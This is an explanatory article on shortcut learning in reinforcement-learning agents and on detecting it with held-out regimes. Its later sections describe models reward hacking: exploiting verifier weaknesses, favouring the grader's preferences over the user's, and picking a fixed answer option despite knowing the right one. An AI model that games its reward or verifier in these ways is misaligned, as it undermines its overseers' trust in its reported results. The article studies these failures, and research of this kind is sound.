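# Using held-out regimes to detect shortcut learning in RL-trained agents

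## Shortcuts, regimes and what it means to hold one out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system that scores well after training may have learned to work out each task from the facts that matter to it, or it may have picked up a rule that works only under its training conditions. Both approaches often score similarly on the training tasks, so one way to distinguish them is to keep some set of conditions (a codebase, a period of market history, a hospital) out of training and test the system there.

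### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

The system being trained is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The *reward* is a number that rates what the agent did, and an *episode* is one attempt at a task. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the full formal version.

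When the agent is a language model, the state is the text of the task description plus everything the model has written and received since. An action is also text, and may contain a command, for example to open a file or run a program. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that in many such environments the only reward is a signal of success or failure at the end of the episode.

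That signal often comes from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks the agent's output and issues the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out the arrangement in its barest form. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier issues a reward R(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it does not. Training then maximises

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and the average runs over prompts and over the responses the model produces. J is simply the probability of acceptance. Whether a response is in fact correct is a separate quantity, c(x, y), and it appears nowhere in J.

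DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero this way. Its verifier compared answers to mathematics problems with the known results and ran code against prepared test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended on the correctness of the final answer, plus a bonus for the required format, and did not constrain the reasoning in between. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method can produce large gains, but it rewards accepted answers however the model arrives at them, which leaves room for a shortcut.

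### Cues, core features and shortcuts

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. The paper acknowledges that researchers had already studied versions of the phenomenon under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

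The simplest demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues uses small images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network, trained on labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, did very well on new images that followed the same pattern. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to sort the images by position. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, since position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars) sorted those images just as well.

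Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both, and fails only when the kind of example changes, while the rule the designer intended still works.

These distinctions need slightly different terms for agents that learn from reward. A *regime* is a set of tasks that share underlying conditions, such as one market period, one codebase or one hospital. A *cue* is a feature that correlates with reward in the training regime but does not determine success in the task, like the position of the stars. A *core feature*, like their shape, determines success in every regime of the class the designer cares about. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a cue, and so earns reward in training but fails where the cue stops predicting reward. The opposite, *general reasoning*,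 here means a decision procedure that relies on core features and so works across a stated class of regimes, whether or not the agent thinks as a person would.

These definitions depend on what the designer wants, and that seems unavoidable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds. The water behind a bird is a spurious feature if the task is to classify each bird by its own characteristics, but if the task were to classify by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's characteristics would be spurious.

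The survey also distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world, as when water birds appear on water more often than land birds do. Others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of water birds. The difference matters when choosing a test regime, because an accident of collection will probably be absent from the next dataset, but a correlation that exists in the world may well appear there too, and a shortcut built on it will keep working.

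### An invented example: the bug-fixing agent

Suppose a company trains a language agent to fix bugs. (The example and its figures are invented.) Each episode starts with a bug report and a copy of the code, and ends when the agent submits an edit. The verifier then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass. Real training environments are much like this. In an overview for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe repositories frozen at a point where some tests fail, with a grader that reruns the tests after the agent has finished. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, treats running the tests as the most faithful reward for such tasks, because a fix counts only if it works.

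In the company's training codebases, developers who know the code write the reports, and 98 out of every 100 reports name the faulty file. An agent can do well there either by reproducing the failure, tracing it back through the code and editing the file where it begins, or by simply editing the file the report names. On those 98 tasks both policies lead to the same file, and they earn the same reward if the agent is equally good at repairs under each. The file name is the cue, and the path from fault to failure is the core feature.

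Suppose both policies then work on a codebase where customers write the bug reports and describe only symptoms, such as an export button that does nothing. Tracing still works, though perhaps more slowly, but the other policy has no file to open because the reports don't name one.

Real bug reports also contain such cues, though less uniformly. *Agentless* (2024) manually classifies the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software problems, and reports that about half gave the location of the file to edit. The repair systems it compares solved the most issues where the report stated the location in words and the fewest where it gave no clue. *Gotta catch 'em all! Towards File Localisation from Issues at Large* (2025) reviews experiments in which bug-locating programs scored significantly higher on reports that named some of the affected files or classes.

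These results show that location clues make the work easier, but not that training taught any agent to depend on them. Agentless is a fixed procedure built around an off-the-shelf model, GPT-4o, and its developers did not train it by reinforcement learning. In a statistical analysis of repair agents running on three language models, *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found no significant effect from a generic mention of code in the report (an odds ratio of 0.97, where 1 means no effect). A generic mention is a much weaker clue than the name of the faulty file, so this result does not contradict the others, but it is a reason not to treat the invented agent as representative of real ones.

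### Levels of holding out

A *held-out regime* is one that the developers use only for testing, never for training or tuning. Tuning is easy to neglect. If the developers use scores in the new codebase to choose between ten versions of the agent, that codebase has helped to shape the agent even though no training took place in it.

Tests vary considerably in how much they hold out. Most evaluations of language agents hold out little. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that training and testing usually take place in the same environment, and often on the same tasks. Tests that hold out more fall into three levels, for which the literature has no settled names.

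| What is new in the test | For the bug-fixing agent | Terms in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Fresh bug reports from the training codebases | Same-distribution testing (Kirk and colleagues); in-domain (Liu and colleagues) |
| The regime | A codebase absent from training | Domain generalisation (Kirk and colleagues); still in-domain for Liu and colleagues, whose example is shopping on Amazon and then on eBay |
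| The kind of environment | Booking travel on a website | Cross-environment transfer (Xi and colleagues); cross-domain (Liu and colleagues) |

Testing on new tasks became common in reinforcement learning through video games. Researchers had usually tested agents on the same games and levels used in training, so an agent could score well by memorising them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a program builds each level from a seed number, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and some of the gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

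The same group then built Procgen, a suite of sixteen procedurally generated games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels. These agents seemed to make progress, becoming competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

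Such tests are good at detecting memorisation but cannot detect a shortcut, because the cue is still present in the test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin lies at the right-hand end of every level in both training and test, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every fresh level. Researchers later had to move the coin to find out which of the two their agents had learned.

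The bug-fixing case allows a rough calculation. Let J_trace and J_name be the expected rewards of the two policies. They earn the same on every task where the report names the faulty file, and no reward is below 0 or above 1. Their averages can therefore differ by at most the share of tasks without the cue:

|J_trace − J_name| ≤ 0.02.

Testing on ten thousand fresh reports from the same codebases instead of five hundred would measure that difference more precisely, but would not make it bigger. The overall score would give a developer no reason to suspect the file names. A developer who already suspected them could pick out the two odd reports in each hundred and score them separately, which amounts to building a small new regime by hand.

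The two policies can behave differently in a new regime of the same kind, where the work and the tools stay the same but the surrounding conditions change. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used such a change to test image recognition, again with systems that did not learn by reinforcement. Its pictures came from twenty automatic wildlife cameras, and programs that learned to identify animals at some camera sites generalised poorly to the others. However, a change of site or codebase is not enough by itself to make the policies behave differently. If developers write the reports in the new codebase too, and still name the faulty file, the shortcut will do as well there as it did in training.

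Testing in a new kind of environment changes far more at once. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one of five environments, among them a web shop, a simulated household and a crafting game, and tested them in the others. These environments differ in background knowledge, the form of the observations and the available actions. An agent may fail in the household because it relied on a cue in the web shop, or only because it has never had to open a fridge. Such tests are useful for measuring how widely a skill carries over, but poor at detecting one particular shortcut.

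### What changes between one regime and another

*Dataset shift* is any difference between training data and the data a system receives later. The most common kind is probably *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right response to any given input does not. A new codebase might have longer files and more networking faults, but the same report about the same code would still call for the same fix. In *concept shift*, the right response to a given input changes. *Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, as when more of the faults lie in configuration files.

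A shortcut can keep working under a very large covariate shift. The file-name rule will still earn reward in a new codebase that is ten times the size and in another programming language, as long as the reports name the right file. It fails if the reports no longer name a file, as with the customers' reports. It also fails if they name the wrong one, for example because the reports in some codebase name the file that displayed the error message when the fault is usually elsewhere.

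The misleading file names don't fit neatly into the textbook categories of shift, because the kind of shift depends on which features one considers. The relation between the file name and the outcome has changed, but the relation between the outcome and the report and code together has not, since tracing the failure still leads to the right file.

A test for shortcuts must keep the relation between the core features and success the same. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore treats a drop in performance on shifted data as only a sign of a possible shortcut. Suppose the maintainers of the new codebase want every repair made in a separate compatibility layer, and their tests reject any edit to the original file. An agent that traced each fault perfectly and repaired it at its source would fail every task without having taken a shortcut.

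## How reinforcement learning teaches an agent a shortcut

On 98 of every 100 training tasks, the hypothetical bug-fixing agent can find the faulty file either by tracing the failure or by reading the file name in the bug report, and the tests pass either way. How training turns rewards into changes in behaviour determines which method the agent learns.

### What a reward reinforces

One common training method for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less so. The reward covers the attempt as a whole. If an attempt succeeds after the agent has both read a file name and followed an error through the code, the update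 can strengthen its response to both, since nothing in the reward marks either one as the reason for the success. (A weak verifier, which also pays for bad work, opens up further shortcuts.)

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how strongly such an update pushes a model that is choosing between two kinds of answer. If the model gives the first kind with probability h, and the group contains n attempts, the expected push towards the first kind is

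(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average rewards that the two kinds earn on that task. The push favours whichever kind pays more at the moment. It fades once the model nearly always gives the same kind, because a group then seldom contains both. To a first approximation it also spills over to other tasks, to the extent that the same parameters control the choice there.

The formula shows what may happen to the bug-fixing agent (the figures are again invented). Suppose that early in training the agent succeeds 60% of the time when it opens the named file, but only 30% when it traces, because tracing takes many steps and it still does them badly. On the 98 tasks with a file name, the gap is 0.3 in favour of the name. On the other two only tracing can succeed, so the gap there is 0.3 the other way. If the pushes spill over fully between tasks, the average gap is

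0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.288

in favour of the file name, and the agent traces less and less. Now suppose that its tracing improves anyway, until it too succeeds 60% of the time. The 98 tasks no longer push in either direction, and the other two contribute an average gap of only 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 towards tracing, a twenty-fourth of the earlier one. The factor h(1 − h) weakens the push further, since by then the agent rarely traces. The reward does contain some information against the shortcut, but it arrives late and has little force.

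In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) removed even that information. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option questions whose correct answer was always option A, and trained language models on them with GRPO. On new questions with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% right. After training on shuffled options, the same model got about 67% right. Some models worked out the correct number and still chose A.

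Larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy under the same reward. This may be partly because, under the formula, a model that already solves nearly every question gains little by choosing A. But high initial accuracy does not fully explain the result, since Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's susceptibility must be measured during training and cannot be inferred from its accuracy beforehand.

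### Why the easier feature tends to come first

In the bug-fixing example, the agent learned to rely on the file name because it was easier to act on. Neural networks also favour features that are easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it).

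In one study, researchers built artificial data with two features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The other was usually less reliable but took up more of the input, for instance because its values were many times larger. The researchers then compared how much each network relied on the second feature with how much the statistically best classifier did. When the second feature took up enough of the input, networks could prefer it even though it was less reliable. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

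*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme case, in which networks given one simple feature and 249 complex ones relied only on the simple one. Their performance stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. Both works trained classifiers on labelled data, so their results apply to reinforcement learning (RL) only by analogy, though RL agents use the same general kind of network.

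### Correlations that the agent creates

In all of these cases, the correlation was in the data before training began. A reinforcement learning agent also produces its own data, because its actions determine which states it visits next. Its habits can therefore create correlations in that data between features that are unrelated in the environment.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an early example of shortcut learning in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Their agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving forward. Maps of what influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the same training reward as one that saw the game. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels by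 about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

"Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" introduced the term *observational overfitting* for when an agent overfits to parts of its observations that have no bearing on how the environment works. In the paper's mathematical model, an observation combines features that all levels share with features specific to one level. With a single training level, policies that combine the two kinds of features in any proportion do equally well, so training performance does not determine how much the agent relies on each.

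An agent can infer Sonic's position from a timer only if it reaches the same places at the same times on every run. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a general account of such correlations under the name *policy confounding*.

Their main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It receives a reward of +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, and has to if it moves at random, because its location then doesn't indicate the colour. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals the signal and it can stop using its memory.

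To define the effect, let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network uses, such as the location alone. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the corresponding inequality holds for what comes next,

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a),

where s′ is the following state. The left-hand sides cover only the states that the policy actually visits. The *do* on the right, a notation from causal inference, means setting Φ to its value by intervention, so the right-hand sides cover every state with that value, visited or not. In the maze, an agent that follows the best policy always receives +1 at the green goal. If someone simply placed it there, it might have seen either colour, and the reward could be +1 or −1.

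Suau and colleagues trained agents in the maze with PPO, a standard method that learns only from data the current policy collects. For the test, they added a patch of ice that slid the agent from one path to the other. Scores on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents committed to their preferred routes.

The researchers switched the colour in an agent's memory at various points in training and measured how much its choices changed. After 10,000 steps, the switch strongly affected its choices near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the start and no longer near the goals. The agent had learned to use the colour, which was the core feature, and then abandoned it, so agents don't always learn a shortcut first.

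More varied experience helped in some cases. DQN, a method that learns from a store of past experience, did well on the icy maze when the store held 100,000 experiences and worse when it held 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones prevented PPO's decline in this maze, but random actions did not help in Key2Door, a maze where the agent must fetch a key before it opens a door.

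A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), uses Key2Door to show that the way the update is calculated also matters. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the cell beside the door. If the training program weights each action by its expected return, moving on to the door has a weight of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the rare failures add nothing to the update. If the program first subtracts the average return for that location, which gives the *advantage*, the weights become 0.305 and −0.695, and each failure affects the update more than each success.

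Agents trained on advantages coped when the test forced them off their usual path, but agents trained on raw returns failed. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO implementations do, made the advantage-trained agents fail too. The experiments used three very simple environments designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

Policy confounding makes shortcuts harder to anticipate, because the cues come from the agent's own behavior and a designer will not find them by searching the training tasks. For example, a bug-fixing agent might learn to submit after its tenth command because, in its own runs, the fix was always complete by then.

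### A cue that sets off needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language agents learn shortcuts when choosing tools. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematical ones, which usually call for Python. In each run, they added a cue to every question of one type. The cue had nothing to do with whether a question needed a tool, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

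For the test, they gave the agent each question twice, with and without the cue, and calculated

ΔTool = π̂(T | x, a) − π̂(T | x),

where x is the question, a is the cue, T is a tool that the question does not need, and π̂ is the observed rate at which the agent chose that tool. Because the question stays the same, a clearly positive difference points to the cue.

The three cues that suggested searching went into the factual half. The table shows their effect on mathematical problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, which was not used in training.

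| Cue added to the factual half | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) | GSM8K accuracy with / without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag resembling a web-index entry | +19.9 | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| A tag reading "REFERENCE" | +7.7 | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| An instruction to put the answer in tags | +21.7 | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |

After training without any cue, the same additions changed the search rate by less than 2 points. Spillover from GRPO's updates explains the pattern fairly well. On a factual question, attempts that search tend to earn higher rewards than those that don't, so the update makes searching more likely on that prompt, which includes the cue. Some of that change carries over to math problems with the same cue.

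The web-index tag increased searching the most, from 0.9% to 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The agent could run a needless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, so its final answers barely showed the effect. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, although it raised the search rate by only 9.5 points. Needless searches probably don't explain that whole drop, so the cue may also have affected the answers in some other way.

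Cues that suggested code, such as the header of a programming notebook, had almost no such effect when added to the mathematical half. On factual questions from the training source, the three code cues changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3, +0.7 and +5.2 points, close to the changes after training without cues (−0.7, 0.0 and +4.1). Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, since the shortcut formed only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between 45% and 50%.

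The code cues might have been weaker, so the researchers swapped them with the search cues. Search cues in the mathematical half still produced no meaningful rise in needless Python calls. Code cues in the factual half, where the agent did learn, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore seems to have required both a well-learned tool and a cue whose meaning already matched that tool. The evidence that competence with the tool matters is suggestive at best, because each run used one random seed and the experiment compared only two tools, which differ in other ways.

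Competence appears to have the opposite effect in the always-A experiment, where larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. The two results are probably compatible. Choosing A replaces solving the problem, so a model that can already solve it gains little from the shortcut. The web-index tag triggers a skill, searching, and training cannot link the tag to searching unless it has reinforced searching.

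The shortcut also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with search. Using the answer-tag instruction as the cue, Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions containing it that were paired with search. At 100%, the cue added 21.7 points of needless searches on DeepMath; at 80% it added 11.7, and at 70% it added none. If this held generally, a moderate share of counterexamples in training would prevent such shortcuts, but the result comes from one cue and a short training run.

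A different reward removed the effect without changing the questions. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the training program deducted 0.5 for every call that was not:

r_total = r_task − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

With this reward, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematical problems, with or without the cue, and their accuracy held up. The method requires knowing which decision the shortcut affects and having a judge that can assess that decision. It would not correct a dependence the designer had not thought of, such as relying on a list of available actions that the training environment happens to supply.

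### Variety in the training data

Designers can also change the data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied robot policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each typically recorded with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. When three policies trained on such a collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different part of the collection.

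Xing and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let u be what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and v what does not, such as the camera angle. Assume that the dataset has two equal parts with no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each part. The normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

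Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the parts, measured as the sum of four entropies in bits. If each part shows one object from one angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each part, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. Overlap between the parts lowers the upper limit on Ī further.

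Experiments with a real robot arm gave the same result. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on two objects, each filmed by a different camera, and the policy often ignored the instruction and performed the task associated with the camera. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. On combinations of camera and object not seen in training, the success rate rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the shortcut score assigned by human observers fell from 0.6 to 0.

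More variety in training can also strengthen a shortcut. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle. Success on new combinations of task and angle dropped to zero because the extra angles had made the camera view a better predictor of the task.

The calculation concerns the data, not the learning method, so an agent that learns from reward should face the same risk. Suppose the bug-fixing agent trains on two codebases, one with only networking faults and one with only configuration faults. It could learn to recognise the codebase and open the usual folder without reading the bug report. Adding more faults of the same kinds would not help much, but adding a third kind of fault to both codebases would help in the same way that the third object helped the robot.

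## Shortcuts, wrong goals, reward hacking and local knowledge

Suppose the bug-fixing agent scores badly on a new codebase. It may have relied on file names that the new reports leave out, or it may be unable to do anything sensible in unfamiliar code. It may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have learned to satisfy the training tests without fixing the bugs. It may also be applying knowledge that was correct for the old codebase but is wrong for the new one. The agent would behave somewhat differently in a held-out regime under each explanation.

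| Explanation | What the agent does in a held-out regime | What happens to its score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Follows the cue, wherever it now points | Falls only where the cue no longer predicts reward |
| Loss of capability | Nothing sensible | Falls, with or without the cue |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues the wrong end | Falls where that end and the intended one come apart |
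| Reward hacking | Satisfies the verifier without doing the task | Stays high if the verifier has the same weakness, though the task remains undone |
| Legitimate local knowledge | Acts on facts about the training regime | Falls, then recovers if the agent learns the new facts |

The explanations can overlap because "shortcut" describes the rule an agent has learned, while "loss of capability" and "goal misgeneralization" describe how an agent fails. If a report names no file, an agent that relies on file names may open files at random and seem to have lost its capability. If the report names the wrong file, the same agent may competently rewrite working code.

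### Loss of capability

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal way to tell an incompetent agent from a misdirected one. It compares two accounts of the agent's path τ through the environment. On one account, the agent is pursuing some reward R. On the other, it is a mere device that follows a fixed rule d from observations to actions. The probabilities of the path are then

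p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior weight of each reward or rule. If the agent earns little in the new environment but p_agent is higher on average, it is pursuing a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried the method on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so a researcher will usually have to judge from what the agent does.

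The score alone is not enough, even when it drops to zero. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* with a language model they had fine-tuned to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0.

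Apart from the label, the questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. It had come to reply almost always as Alice, who refuses B questions. Because the researchers designed the model to fail in this way, the experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, not that it is common. (Training can also erode a skill outright, which is called forgetting.)

Barzdukas and colleagues class shortcut learning as a capability failure. Under the definition used here, it need not be one, because an agent that follows a misleading file name may still be able to trace a fault.

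### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. In their best-known experiment, they trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin next to the end wall, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

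To test whether the agents were heading for the end wall or simply to the right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 trials, an agent that reached the wall kept going through it. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

"Run to the right" fits the definition of a shortcut, with the coin's position as the cue. This shortcut concerns what the agent aims for, while the file-name rule concerns how it gets there. An agent can also come to value a step towards the goal more than the goal itself. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained them with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the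 keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. The bug-fixing example had the same share of exceptions, and there training only weakly discouraged the shortcut. Weak discouragement may be enough if training is long enough (200 million steps in CoinRun), but that probably depends on the task. In a maze where the goal always appeared within an area around the top right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

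*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Chance can affect which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

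Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They attribute the preference largely to how the agents detect colour. Yellow appears in both the red and green image channels, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, though their training differed only in the random seed. Results from one agent therefore may not hold for another trained the same way.

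In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 learned one goal and then another. Each test maze contained two objects, and the tests covered all 276 pairings of 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape absent from training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the clear-cut cases among the rest.

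Shape usually influenced the learned goal more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions. For example, the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red to diamonds. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened the preference for red. The agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

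Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. For an agent with one goal g and no initial preferences, the predicted value of another object x is

V(x) = V(g) × k(x, g) / k(g, g),

where k measures how similar two objects are to the network, as estimated from the agents' choices. With the published estimates, an agent trained on a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red one, and a red ring about 25% as much. On training histories left out of the fitting, the full model had an average error (a KL divergence) of 0.153, compared with 0.207 for a version that considered only the last stage of training and 0.368 for assigning every outcome the same probability.

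A designer who knows only the final training task therefore lacks useful information about what the agent will pursue elsewhere. However, all the experiments used mazes, and each training history had only one random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, the patterns are more reliable as averages than as predictions about any one agent.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a weakness in the verifier instead of doing the task. In the notation introduced earlier, R(x, y) = 1 while c(x, y) = 0. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward may be specified perfectly but the agent scores poorly on it in the new environment. A reward hacker, by contrast, scores well on the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that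 modern agents often cheat this way.

A weakness in the verifier is a cue, because it correlates with reward but doesn't determine success in the task. If the weakness exists only in the training regime, a hack that exploits it is also a shortcut, and the agent's score will fall where the verifier is sound. If the held-out regime's verifier has the same weakness, the hack will keep earning reward, and only a separate check of the work can reveal it.

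How an agent behaves under a different verifier depends on what it learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes a narrow habit tied to one kind of test from *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A narrow habit should fail under a new verifier, but a reward-seeking agent may find a weakness in it.

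To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's. In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training, this difference tended to grow over the run. It was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 points in the unmodified model.

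*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exploits in fine-tuning data lead to hacking during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on a number puzzle with an exploitable verifier and used a separate check to record whether the models had solved it. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the verifier. The researchers then fine-tuned the others before reinforcement learning on a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to contain exploits. Two models that had not hacked before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, now reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training, while Llama 3.1-8B still did not learn to hack.

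Khalifa and colleagues then gave three trained models problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training. The table shows the share of apparently successful solutions that a monitoring model judged to be hacks.

| Model | Before any of this training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
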